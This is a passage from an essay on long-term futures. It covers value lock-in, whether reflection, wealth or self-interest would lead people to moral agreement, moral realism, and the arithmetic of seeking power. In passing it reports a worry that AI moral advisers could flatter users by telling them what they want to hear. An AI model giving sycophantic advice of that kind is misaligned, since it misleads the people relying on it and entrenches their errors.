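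These numbers are also invented. A short list of prohibitions is not necessarily safe, since many past societies would have included heresy or blasphemy. The safest acts to ban are probably those that would themselves close off the future, because banning them keeps more possibilities open than it removes.

Even a good rule needs somebody to enforce it for ever, and whoever can do that can also enforce other rules. MacAskill warns that a minimal set of shared norms might lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. Temporary rules carry some of the same risk. A reader replying to MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) pointed out that a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions could gradually become a lock-in.

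### The case for stability

If people do nothing, competition may replace their values with ones that only help their holders grow. A society may need some stability even to stay open, because a liberal democracy that cannot defend itself may give way to a regime that permits no further change.

People alive today also have some claim to the survival of what they love. Someone who cares about a religion, a language or friendship between humans wants that thing to last, and it may not be enough for them that later generations will approve of whatever replaces it. Those generations might approve only because somebody designed them to. This reason for preserving present values is stronger for people who think that values depend on the people who hold them.

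Freezing a fairly decent world would lose most of the possible value if the target is narrow, but it might prevent something worse than stagnation, such as a civilisation filling the galaxy with suffering. People who think such an outcome is likely, or who care mainly about preventing suffering, could reasonably give up the chance of the best futures to avoid it.

Finnveden and colleagues think the most secure society would be one that stopped changing. It could halt technological progress and forbid any philosophical enquiry that might unsettle its values, which would let even an incoherent set of values last. But a society that stops inventing too early may be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and on a linear view such a society would achieve almost none of the value it could have.

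A more flexible society would have to tell drift from learning. Finnveden and colleagues propose, as one test, describing an experienced AI's conclusions to a copy that has not had the same experiences. If the copy is sure that the experienced AI has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, the institution should suspect drift. But a slave owner of 1700 would probably have reacted the same way to the opinions of an abolitionist descendant, however good the descendant's arguments. A test that flags every corruption of the original values may therefore flag moral progress too. The institution could instruct its copies to hear the full argument before they judge, but then it would have to trust them to change their minds for good reasons.

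MacAskill acknowledges that declining to lock in one's values might seem "morally reckless", since a fascist regime could take over later. He adds that a fascist could say the same about communism or liberal democracy. This reasoning gives every faction a motive to seize control before its rivals do, without making the best faction more likely to win. MacAskill expects the winners of such contests to be more sadistic, narcissistic and manipulative than average. Anyone who hopes to make present values permanent therefore has to consider whose values the winner would choose.

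## Whether reflection, wealth or self-interest would lead most people to the good

Many people expect the future to go well if competition does not determine society's values and nobody locks them in. They think that with enough time, wealth and good advice, most people would work out what is best and do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls this widespread, accurate and motivational agreement WAM-convergence, and assumes that it would produce a mostly-great future. The essay considers whether WAM-convergence would happen under "reasonably good conditions", meaning that nothing such as extinction, an early lock-in or runaway competition prevents it.

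In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that MacAskill has met a surprising number of people who expect convergence, including some who doubt that there are moral facts. These people think that even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future. This is consistent, because if reflection leads nearly everyone to the same moral views, it matters little who does the reflecting. Someone who would be horrified to see a random stranger rule the world for ever, however wisely advised, does not really expect convergence and is counting on something else, such as bargaining between people who disagree.

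In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (April 2026), Moorhouse listed some optimistic positions he considers coherent. One is to want whatever is ultimately valuable without knowing what it is, and to trust the processes that guide the future to find it. He thinks such positions may be harder to defend than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

### Christiano's case for optimism

Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) is the classic statement of the optimistic side. It describes two routes to a good future. In one, people who want good lives for themselves bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good. Christiano placed most of his hope in the altruists.

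He expected people who care about the distant future to end up controlling it, because patient savers have an advantage. The outcome would then depend on what those people want, and he thought their wishes were fairly benign. People seem to reason in a more public-spirited way about the far future than about their own affairs, and they dislike the idea of making hasty opinions permanent. Even those who care most about their own family or nation rarely want to spend a large share of civilisation's resources on themselves. He admitted that he knew mostly academics and intellectuals. He concluded that, with successful bargaining, a future shaped by humanity's long-term wishes would be worse by his own standards than one shaped by his own values, by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000".

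This is not very optimistic on the scale Moorhouse and MacAskill use. If Christiano's own values would lead to the best feasible future, losing a factor of 10 leaves 0.1, which is well below the 0.5 required for a mostly-great future and at the top of MacAskill's range of 5–10%. Christiano was mainly arguing against the fear that selection would remove altruism, and a person can accept his argument and still believe that most of the possible value will be lost.

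The factor of 10 is also a guess. Christiano reasoned that wanting one's own nation to flourish is not very different from wanting people to flourish. That is plausible when the choice is between groups of humans who can all live equally well. But if creating minds very unlike ours is by far the best use of resources, a preference for one's own kind could reduce the value achieved by much more than a factor of 10. When a commenter said that Christiano had assumed people's values would survive the transition to machine intelligence, Christiano agreed that he had not addressed this. He thought it more likely than not that people would manage the transition, but put the chance below 90%.

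### Agreement about health, wealth and freedom

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many moral disputes turn out to be disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different effects on society. This can make it seem that humanity already shares its basic values and has only details left to settle.

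Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence of agreement about the purposes. Similarly, the rival accounts of wellbeing imply similar choices today but very different ones once people can design new kinds of minds. Two moral views can also agree on the most important improvements and disagree about what to do after those are made. If the target is narrow, the remaining disagreements are enough for each view's best future to lose most of the value by the other view's standards.

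Some present agreement may also result from pressure. People who express strange moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice. Such pressure can produce real agreement, but it leads towards the views of whoever is strongest, which need not be right.

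The reply also points out that people have reflected little so far, so their views may move much further apart with more reflection. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In a footnote, Forethought models each person's view as a random walk from a common starting point, in which the average distance between two views grows with the square root of the time spent reflecting.

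The model implies less divergence than the picture of the walkers does. Two people who walk in straight lines are about 16,000 times as far apart after a hundred miles as after ten metres, but if they wander at random, they are only about 127 times as far apart. The model also assumes that nothing draws views together. If good arguments pull people back towards some common view, and pull harder the further they stray, the distance between their views eventually stops growing. Whether anything has this effect depends partly on whether there are moral facts.

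The reply therefore shows that present agreement does not establish future agreement, but it does not prove that views will diverge. Nearly everyone thinks that pointless suffering is bad in itself, so some agreement is about ends rather than means. That agreement could help prevent the worst futures, but a society could abolish pointless suffering and still be far too small, or create the wrong kinds of lives, by the standards of a fussy view.

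### Whether moral progress will continue

Most people today think moral opinion has improved over the past few centuries, for example on slavery and the treatment of women. If something reliable has driven the improvement, moral opinion may keep improving until people reach the right view.

One difficulty in judging moral progress is that our values come largely from the society around us, so it is no surprise that history seems to have been moving towards them. People whose values had developed in some other direction would also see a long record of progress. Forethought illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends standing along a beach at sunset each see a line of light on the water that points straight at them. Each could think they were lucky to be standing in the right place.

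There may still have been progress, but this shows that the appearance of progress is weak evidence of it. A better test would be whether people in the past would have accepted the change by their own standards if they had known the relevant facts. Some changes probably pass this test. For example, defenders of slavery often relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. But the test gives no support to changes that came about through conquest or fashion.

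How much progress people see also depends on their moral view. People who hold the total view could regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Few people mention such losses because it is often taboo to say that an accepted change was for the worse.

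Even if moral progress has been real, it might also stop. It may have come from a single wave of liberal ideas, when other ideas could easily have spread instead. It may have depended on an economy that rewarded free and educated workers, in which case it could end when human labour no longer has economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to avoid war and make trade easier. None of these causes would reliably lead people to the right answers about digital minds or population size.

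Something that leads to moral improvement on some problems may not work on others. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. People who are never created cannot complain about being left out. Developers could design digital servants to enjoy their work and never object to it, even if the arrangement was wrong.

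This may be the strongest reply to the argument from progress, but victims have not always had to speak for themselves. Campaigners have won some reforms on behalf of animals. Those reforms have been small relative to the scale of farming, though, and the campaigners could point to animals that were visibly in pain. Campaigners for contented digital servants would have much less evidence to point to.

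OscarD, a reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, offered two other reasons to expect progress. People who are richer, happier and less damaged by their childhoods may have more energy for thinking about ethics. And most people follow the norms of polite society, so a few who sincerely look for the truth could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse agreed with the point about energy, but said the very rich still have other things to do with their leisure and still compete for status. He accepted the point about influence only if better moral views tend to be more persuasive, and he worried that some bad views spread more easily even among people who reason well.

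OscarD answered that truth does not need to be the main thing that makes an idea spread. If an idea's truth is otherwise unrelated to how well it spreads, people who seek the truth still provide some push in the right direction. A small model supports this up to a point. Suppose that truth-seekers move public opinion one step towards the right view in each generation, while fashion moves it ten steps one way or the other at random. After 100 generations, the steady push adds up to 100 steps, and the random movement is typically about as large. After 10,000 generations, the push adds up to 10,000 steps and the random movement to about 1,000.

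So a steady pull toward the truth wins in the end, but with these numbers its effect takes thousands of years to stand out, and people may make the most important decisions much sooner. The model also treats the popularity of false ideas as noise that cancels out. But an idea that spreads because it is simple, flattering or hard to question keeps those advantages, so it pulls in the same wrong direction in every generation. Truth-seekers then make progress only if their pull is stronger.

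### Superintelligent advice

Perhaps people disagree about ethics because human minds are bad at it. Bostrom once compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. AI systems could be cleverer, more consistent and less biased than people. They could settle disputes about facts and point out mistakes that people would recognise once they saw them. Thinking might take so few resources that each person could run billions of simulations of what they would believe after millions of years of reflection, starting from different assumptions.

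Moorhouse and MacAskill accept most of this and expect AI systems eventually to reason about ethics better than any human, but they doubt that people will follow the advice. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. A religious believer or an environmentalist may similarly want an AI that reasons from the principles they already hold. The AI's advice, however good, would then not address whether those principles are right.

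Others might hear the conclusion and ignore it. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests deserve special weight. You would probably buy the present anyway. Many people would regard their perfectly reflective self as a stranger whose opinions they have no reason to follow.

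The reasons might also be impossible to convey. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought with a much better mind might not persuade you now.

This last point is weaker than the others because it depends on a deadline. A Sumerian priest who had lived for 4,500 years and watched printing and computers arrive might understand online privacy very well. People who live much longer and can improve their own minds might work through the arguments a step at a time. Advice could therefore help more in a society that postpones its irreversible decisions than in one that has to divide up the galaxies within a few decades.

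AI moral advice might also be bad. Developers can train a skill more easily when they have many examples with undisputed answers, but people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said it was not crazy to worry that AI systems would produce something that resembles moral reasoning but mostly tells people what they want to hear, and a commenter raised a similar worry about flattering or incompetent advice. If this happens, people will become more confident in their initial views and drift further apart, each believing that a superior mind agrees.

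The replies show that good advice is not enough to lead most people to the good. A society with honest advisers would probably still make far fewer mistakes, because it would have its facts right. But only people who already want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to let an adviser change their aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most people today want particular things, including power, and they see no reason why access to advice would change that.

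### What very rich people do with their money

People tend to run out of things they want for themselves. A second house adds less to a life than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing, whereas saving a tenth life may matter as much as saving the first. The people who control future resources may be millions or billions of times richer than people are today, so even those with only a weak wish to do good might devote nearly all of their spending to it.

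Economists can express this with a simple formula. Let x be what a person spends on herself and y what she spends on doing good, and let the value she gets be

U = a × ln(x) + y,

where a measures how much she cares about her own comfort and ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more and more slowly. An extra dollar on herself is worth a/x to her, and an extra dollar on doing good is always worth 1. She therefore spends everything on herself until x reaches a, and gives away everything beyond it. If a is $1 million, a person with $500,000 gives nothing, a person with $10 million gives 90%, and a person with $1 billion gives 99.9%. If she cares a thousand times less about doing good, the threshold rises to $1 billion, but a person with $1 trillion still gives 99.9%.

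Moorhouse and MacAskill think the reasoning is sound but supports a different conclusion. The surplus goes to whichever desire weakens most slowly as it is satisfied, and that may not be the desire to do good. Some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Others might want larger works of art than their rivals have, and that desire never runs out because the rivals can always build more. Suppose the person in the formula also gets 1.01 from each dollar she spends on collecting galaxies. She then spends slightly less than $1 million on herself, puts everything else into galaxies and gives away nothing.

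The example shows how much depends on a small difference, but not how common such wants are, and most people today have no settled opinion about owning galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look at what very rich people do now. They estimate the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return.

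The $50 billion figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a Forethought footnote explains, nobody measured it directly. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so Moorhouse and MacAskill assigned them about a quarter of the giving. This assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, so the estimate cannot show whether that share rises with wealth.

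Billionaires also reinvest most of their income. Another footnote puts giving at perhaps 20–50% of what they spend, which would mean that they spend only $100–250 billion a year in total. The 6% therefore compares their gifts with income that they mostly haven't spent yet. They might give it away later, pass it to their children or never decide. Some who want to give find it hard to do so. Bridgespan (2026), a consultancy that advises philanthropists, quotes an expert who is humbled by how little anyone understands about what would increase giving, even among people committed to giving away much of their wealth.

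However, the formula predicts that a billionaire with any steady wish to do good should already be giving on a vast scale, and billionaires give away only about 0.3% of their wealth each year. Someone saving to give later would fit the formula, but so would someone who enjoys being richer than other people. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that abundance will probably raise the share of resources spent altruistically, but gives no strong reason to expect that most resources will be. That seems right. Even an altruist with a galaxy to spend has to choose an aim, and she can't learn from her wealth which one is correct.

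### The baker and the by-product

Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of their self-interest, not their benevolence. Humanity is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, although hardly anyone was trying to enrich humanity. Perhaps self-interested people will likewise make the future good without aiming to. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a ship's crew who don't care about reaching the island but lose their wages if they do their jobs badly, and the ship still arrives if they all do their jobs well enough.

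Self-interest would lead people to the good only if what they want for themselves is connected to what is best overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one view on which the connection might be close. Suppose the value of the future is the total wellbeing in it, and anyone who has a truly good experience tends to recognise it as good. People seeking the best for themselves would then discover the same experiences and fill their lives with them. But the best experiences may be available only to minds very different from ours, just as a bat cannot learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interested people would have no reason to create such minds.

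Without that view, self-interest can fail to lead people to the good in several ways. People may create bad lives, such as those of miserable digital servants, if it suits them. Some people think the beauty of nature matters even if nobody benefits from it. People may also fail to do what is best for themselves. If hedonism is true, the best thing for each of us might be to become a machine for producing pleasant experiences, but most of us would refuse.

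A baker's customers get bread because they can pay him and can go to another baker. Animals and people not yet born can do neither. Self-interest therefore has much the same limit as progress through protest, since both depend on the beneficiaries being able to do something in return.

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* offers a more modest version of the hope. Its premise is that people are generally lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort. The most efficient ways of doing things do not seem to involve suffering, and better technology makes suffering easier to avoid. It concludes that the future will contain less suffering and will therefore be good.

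The first part is fairly persuasive for farming, since an animal uses most of its food to stay alive and grow parts that nobody eats. It is less clear for digital workers, because nobody knows whether the most productive minds would be happy. The final step is the weakest for anyone who thinks the target is narrow, because a galaxy of unconscious machines contains no suffering but, on most views, almost nothing of value either.

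Another possibility is that good things are useful, so people will produce them whatever their goals. Almost any plan requires knowledge, and many require great feats of engineering. If these are valuable in themselves, even selfish or misguided people will add value to the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, but doubt that people would add enough value this way. Someone who reads books because it is useful to be well read will own fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Similarly, people would stop acquiring knowledge once it stopped being useful to them, and they would ignore any great good that had no use.

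These replies succeed if the target is narrow, but they do not show that it is. Moorhouse's list of coherent positions includes a person who thinks a future is great as long as her own neighbourhood is as she wants it and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. Self-interest might well produce a future that satisfies her, but only because her target is wide enough to reach without anyone aiming for it.

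Christiano had also rejected this route. In *Why might the future be good?* he argued that self-interest gives people little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that new generations have minds that enjoy life. He imagined futures like Bostrom's economy without consciousness, and others full of minds that crave survival but have no joy. He suspected that altruists would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. For that, each unit of resources they control must produce over 99 times as much value as a unit anyone else controls. The future would then be worth less than 2% of what it would be worth if altruists controlled everything.

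## How the answer depends on whether there are moral facts

Reflection will lead people to the same moral view only if something draws them to it. Moral realists think moral facts might do this. They believe these facts hold whatever anyone thinks, so careful thinkers might all discover them, as astronomers in different countries found the same distance to the Moon. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that in either case people are unlikely to reach widespread agreement on the right view and act on it. People might learn the moral facts, if there are any, and not care about them. If there are none, people will act on what they care about, but there is little reason to expect their ideals to coincide.

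Someone who finds the idea of moral facts confused can treat the question as a prediction. If humans, aliens and AI systems could all reflect in good conditions, would they arrive at the same ethical views, or would only the humans agree with one another? And would you endorse the views they arrived at?

### If there are moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but they also expect the moral truth to lie further from what people want. If goodness depends on our preferences, it can't be very far from them, but a fact independent of us could be almost anything. For example, it might be that nearly all resources should go to minds with which we have nothing in common, which most people would find weird or even alien.

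Whether people would act on the correct moral view depends on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think moral belief is motivating in itself, so anyone who believes that stealing is wrong is, other things being equal, more averse to stealing. Externalists think a person could sincerely believe this and be no less inclined to steal. If externalism is true, a whole society could agree on the correct view and ignore it, much as many people believe they should give more to charity and don't. If internalism is true, the correct view would motivate anyone who believed it, but people who don't want to change would then have a motive not to learn it.

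The argument from avoidance is the weaker of the two. To avoid a belief, people have to guess roughly what it is, and they and their descendants would have to keep avoiding it for as long as it mattered. The motive to do good also need not be strong, since a very rich person with a weak but steady wish to do good may spend nearly everything on it, unless she has another desire that can never be fully satisfied. Internalism combined with great wealth is therefore probably the most hopeful case for convergence. But AI advisers could make avoidance easier, since people could tell them to avoid certain subjects.

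If moral facts are far from the moral judgements people already make, it is also unclear how anyone could discover them, since people can only investigate them by starting from those judgements. Physicists did get from ordinary observations of moving objects to quantum mechanics, which hardly anyone finds natural, but this worked because ordinary observation was fairly reliable to begin with. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that moral judgement, if it is about independent facts, had no such reliable start.

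### Would evolved beings track moral facts?

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People everywhere tend to think that their survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Selection worked mainly on unreflective tendencies, some of which we seem to share with chimpanzees, and those tendencies shaped our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not blame them.

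Realists have to explain how natural selection's influence on our moral judgements is related to the moral facts. If there is no relation, most of those judgements are probably false. Relying on them would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, where we might arrive, but only by luck. Reflection couldn't correct them, because we can only test some moral judgements against others, and selection has influenced them all.

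Street thinks the alternative, that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral facts, is a poor scientific explanation. Noticing a fire clearly helps an animal, but it is much less clear how noticing a moral fact would. A simpler explanation is that ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation also accounts for people's deep tendency to judge that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group, a judgement many now reject. Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, though she acknowledges that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative.

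If Street is right, a realist can't assume that humans started near the truth or that reflection will bring them closer to it. The same may apply to AI systems. Street notes that any sufficiently strong influence on our judgements, not only evolution, could raise a similar dilemma. AI systems get their values through training, and if that training relies on human judgements, the systems may inherit our mistakes. Agreement between humans and such systems would therefore be weak evidence that either had found the truth.

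Agreement with aliens would be better evidence, but evolved aliens would probably value their survival and their young for the same reasons we do. That kind of agreement also wouldn't help people and aliens choose a future together, because a human and an alien who both believe in putting their own children first want different things.

Street's argument also creates a difficulty for realists who hope that moral beliefs will motivate people. Natural selection can act on moral judgements only through behaviour, so Street assumes that people tend to act on their judgements. The more strongly moral beliefs have motivated people, the more chance selection has had to shape those beliefs for reasons unrelated to truth. Beliefs that never motivated anyone might have escaped this influence, but learning them would do little to improve the future.

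One realist reply is that moral knowledge could be a by-product of other abilities, as knowledge of astrophysics is, since our ancestors didn't need to understand stars. Street answers that astrophysics extends a basic ability to learn about the physical world, which did help our ancestors, and that realists would have to identify a similar basic ability to learn moral facts. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed.

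Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one side of the dilemma is acceptable if a certain claim about value is true, and the other is acceptable if it is false. For example, the claim might be that pleasure is usually good. If it is, selection may have given us many true beliefs about value by making useful things pleasant and leading us to value them. If it isn't, most of our beliefs about value may well be false, and the sceptical conclusion is no longer absurd. This argument helps realists who are already confident that pleasure is good, but it doesn't establish which pleasures are best. On a linear view, they would need to know this to reach a narrow target.

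### Knowing what is good by feeling it

Self-interest would be a better guide to the good if people could recognise a good experience by having it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this idea meta-ethical hedonism. If it is true, very different beings might also move towards the same moral view. Pain is the most persuasive example. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without believing that you are, and perhaps the badness of pain is equally obvious to whoever feels it.

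Street disagrees, arguing that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. If pain is just the sensation, someone could come to enjoy it, and it would be odd to insist that he still had a reason to stop it. If pain is by definition a sensation that one is inclined to stop, its badness depends on that inclination.

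Realists can reply that the badness of pain has to be independent only of what people believe or judge. That seems fair, because a person with a toothache still suffers even if he comes to believe that toothaches aren't bad. But this makes value depend on how beings feel, and beings with different feelings might learn different things about what is good.

Even if people could feel that an experience was good, they might not know which was best. MacAskill points out that an addict may crave a drug without thinking the experience valuable, so strong desire isn't proof of value. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If he was right, there may be no single quantity for people to compare.

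### If there are no moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person judging. Some philosophers count it as a weak form of realism. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. Society would then converge on the right view only if everyone else adopted your present preferences. Those preferences include a special concern that you yourself don't starve, which nobody else is likely to share.

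On a more plausible version of subjectivism, the right view for you is the one you would hold after some ideal process of reflection. People would then converge if their ideal processes all led to the same view. A subjectivist could claim that there is one correct way to reflect, but most are subjectivists because they doubt that such independent standards exist. Someone who doesn't endorse a way of reflecting has no obvious reason to accept its results.

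If there are no moral facts, the main argument against convergence is that ethics has many "free parameters", questions that facts and logic don't settle. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds and sizes of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are happiest. Nobody has had most possible experiences, and a person might have to become someone else to have some of them. Without moral facts, nothing about the experiences themselves settles which is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare hoping for agreement to hoping that two people will pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

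People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle, such as which other goods matter and how to trade them off. Reflection also leaves people to decide which of two conflicting beliefs to give up, how much to value simplicity over intuition, and how far they are willing to move from their present opinions.

Some moral disagreements would reduce the value of the future much more than others. Suppose someone thinks the value of a future is √(h × w), where h and w are the shares of resources that go to happiness and wisdom. An even split is best. Someone else who prefers 60% for happiness and 40% for wisdom would create a future worth 98% of the best by the first person's standards, and even a 90–10 split would be worth 60%. But if the second person gives nothing to wisdom, the value falls to zero. So people can disagree about exact weights and still create futures that each considers mostly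 great. The dangerous disagreements are about what has value at all, or about uses of resources that one person values highly and another considers nearly worthless. Disagreements about which experiences to create are dangerous in this way if a few possible experiences are far better than the rest, which is uncertain.

### Is shared human nature enough?

One reply is that people won't choose experiences at random, because they have similar brains and needs. Two humans who reflect carefully might therefore agree with each other even if neither would agree with an alien. In a footnote, MacAskill considers a version of this idea, that everyone will converge on the brain states to which minds are most strongly attracted and away from those to which they are most averse. He replies that people already value many experiences that they don't find attractive in this sense, such as leaving their comfort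 zone, and many that other people find aversive, such as intense exercise or sad films. These examples show that what people value today can differ from what attracts them. They don't show how much the two would differ after long reflection, but the similarity of our brains doesn't show that they would coincide either.

A better version of the reply doesn't require people to want the same things. Some readers told MacAskill that they expect to care, after reflection, about other people getting what they want, especially people who are now similar to them. Suppose a person thinks any future in which everyone gets what they want on reflection is worth at least 0.6 of the best one. She could be content with a mostly-great future whose inhabitants share few of her other values. But if she gives other people getting what they want a weight of only 0.1, her concern for them barely helps the reply.

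MacAskill doubts that people's reflective preferences will be like this, because reflection may change them and their friends beyond recognition. He compares the hope that they will to a six-year-old's belief that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. But the comparison also raises a problem for how he states the anti-realist's question. If reflection would change a person that much, it is not obvious that her preferences after reflection should determine what is good by her standards.

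### Which reflective self?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines this problem. Carlsmith had taken something like idealised subjectivism as his best guess about ethics, and it explains some mistakes well. For example, a man called Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but would stop caring in that way if he knew it was an unconscious robot. Reflection is also supposed to turn the jumble of human values into something coherent, which is harder than correcting factual mistakes.

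Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny machines to compute something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about. A realist would say that which is true depends on whether galaxy Joe has found the moral facts. A subjectivist can't say this, because the reflection that produced galaxy Joe is supposed to determine what is valuable.

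Smaller changes raise the same question. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. Or suppose people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come to think such bliss is the highest good. They may have discovered how good the experience is, or they may have become addicted. This also poses a problem for meta-ethical hedonism, since the experience would lead people to believe it is good whether they had discovered its value or become addicted.

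A person could use her present attitudes to choose how to reflect, but those attitudes may conflict or not cover the case. She could use the attitudes she would have after reflection, but she would first need to know which reflection to trust. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, and that they partly have to decide here and now what to value.

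This makes convergence harder to define and perhaps less likely, because a person who could reflect in several reasonable ways might reach different views and so fail to converge with herself. But if several endpoints are equally acceptable to her, she could choose one that suits her neighbours, much as whole countries share a language without believing it is the correct one. The argument from free parameters leaves out this hopeful possibility. People would have to want agreement, though, and a view that spreads this way may seem worthless to anyone who reflected alone.

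### Three scenarios

Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities about what would happen in good conditions:

- **No convergence.** Beings with different preferences almost never come to share a view and act on it.
- **Human convergence.** Humans generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems.
- **Broad convergence.** A fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AI systems converge.

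The essay treats human convergence as the least plausible of the three, though many people believe in it. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead everyone to it. Something about the world would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or experiences that reveal their own value. But strong arguments should persuade aliens and AI systems too. The same objection applies to someone who expects to converge only with people of the same nation or religion.

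The reasoning is good but not conclusive. Whatever draws people to the right view might work only on some minds. If people learn what is valuable by feeling it, an unconscious AI system might never learn it, however clever it was, and aliens with different feelings might draw different conclusions. Agreement would then be limited to beings with similar feelings, a group that may not match humanity exactly, since some humans may redesign their own minds. Human convergence is also much more plausible if the target is wide, because rough agreement would then be enough.

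In a world of human convergence, it matters a great deal that humans keep control, but much less which humans do. In a world of broad convergence, it matters most that whoever is in control can reflect well and is free to act on the result. In a world without convergence, people might conclude that they can only get a good future by gaining as much power as possible for themselves.

### The arithmetic of seeking power

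Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that conclusion because they think people should act mainly on the assumption of broad convergence. Their first reason is a calculation of what you could gain by seeking power if there were no convergence. Suppose you have a billionth of all power. The future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power, which is more than your share of power because you might trade with others or influence an important decision. If you spend your life seeking power and become a hundred times as powerful, that fraction rises to a millionth, so you have gained about one part in a million.

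Now suppose there is broad convergence, with an 80% chance of Surviving and a Flourishing of 10%. Raising Surviving by one part in 100,000 would gain 0.00001 × 0.1, also one part in a million. Raising Flourishing by one part in a million would gain slightly less, 0.8 parts in a million. They think a person who devotes a lifetime to the problem can do better than this.

The calculation favors power-seeking in two ways. A billionth of all power is about eight times the average person's share, and the calculation assumes that the attempt to gain more succeeds. If the attempt had only a 1% chance of success, the expected gain would be a hundred times smaller. For comparison, if 100,000 people together raised Flourishing by ten percentage points, each would contribute one part in a million on average.

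But the comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Let p₁ be the probability of no convergence and p₃ the probability of broad convergence. If you could raise Flourishing by one part in 100,000, you should act on broad convergence when

p₃ × 0.000008 > p₁ × 0.000001,

which means that broad convergence has to be only an eighth as likely as no convergence. If you could raise Flourishing by just one part in ten million, broad convergence would have to be more than 12 times as likely. So the conclusion depends on how much influence one person can have, and nobody has measured this.

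The calculation also fails for people who are already extremely powerful, whose ambition is the most dangerous. Suppose someone has a thousandth of all power, and the value of the future by their standards is again ten times their share of power. Becoming a hundred times as powerful would then give them nearly everything they wanted, a gain of about 0.99. In the world of broad convergence, even ensuring both survival and a perfect future would raise the expected value by less, from 0.08 to 1. MacAskill acknowledges this limit in a footnote, though he has other arguments against seeking power.

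The two scenarios also use different standards of value. Without convergence, the best future is best by your own standards, while with broad convergence many kinds of beings would agree on it. Treating a millionth of one best future as equal to a millionth of the other assumes that both futures matter equally. Moorhouse and MacAskill add a second reason, which they call much more debatable. MacAskill thinks he would care more about what happens in a world of broad convergence, because he would be more likely to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos. Without convergence, his considered values would probably be closer to common sense. If so, he could be satisfied with a fairly ordinary good future and would have little need for power. Someone with vast and unusual ideals would not have this reason for restraint.

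### When the inhabitants approve

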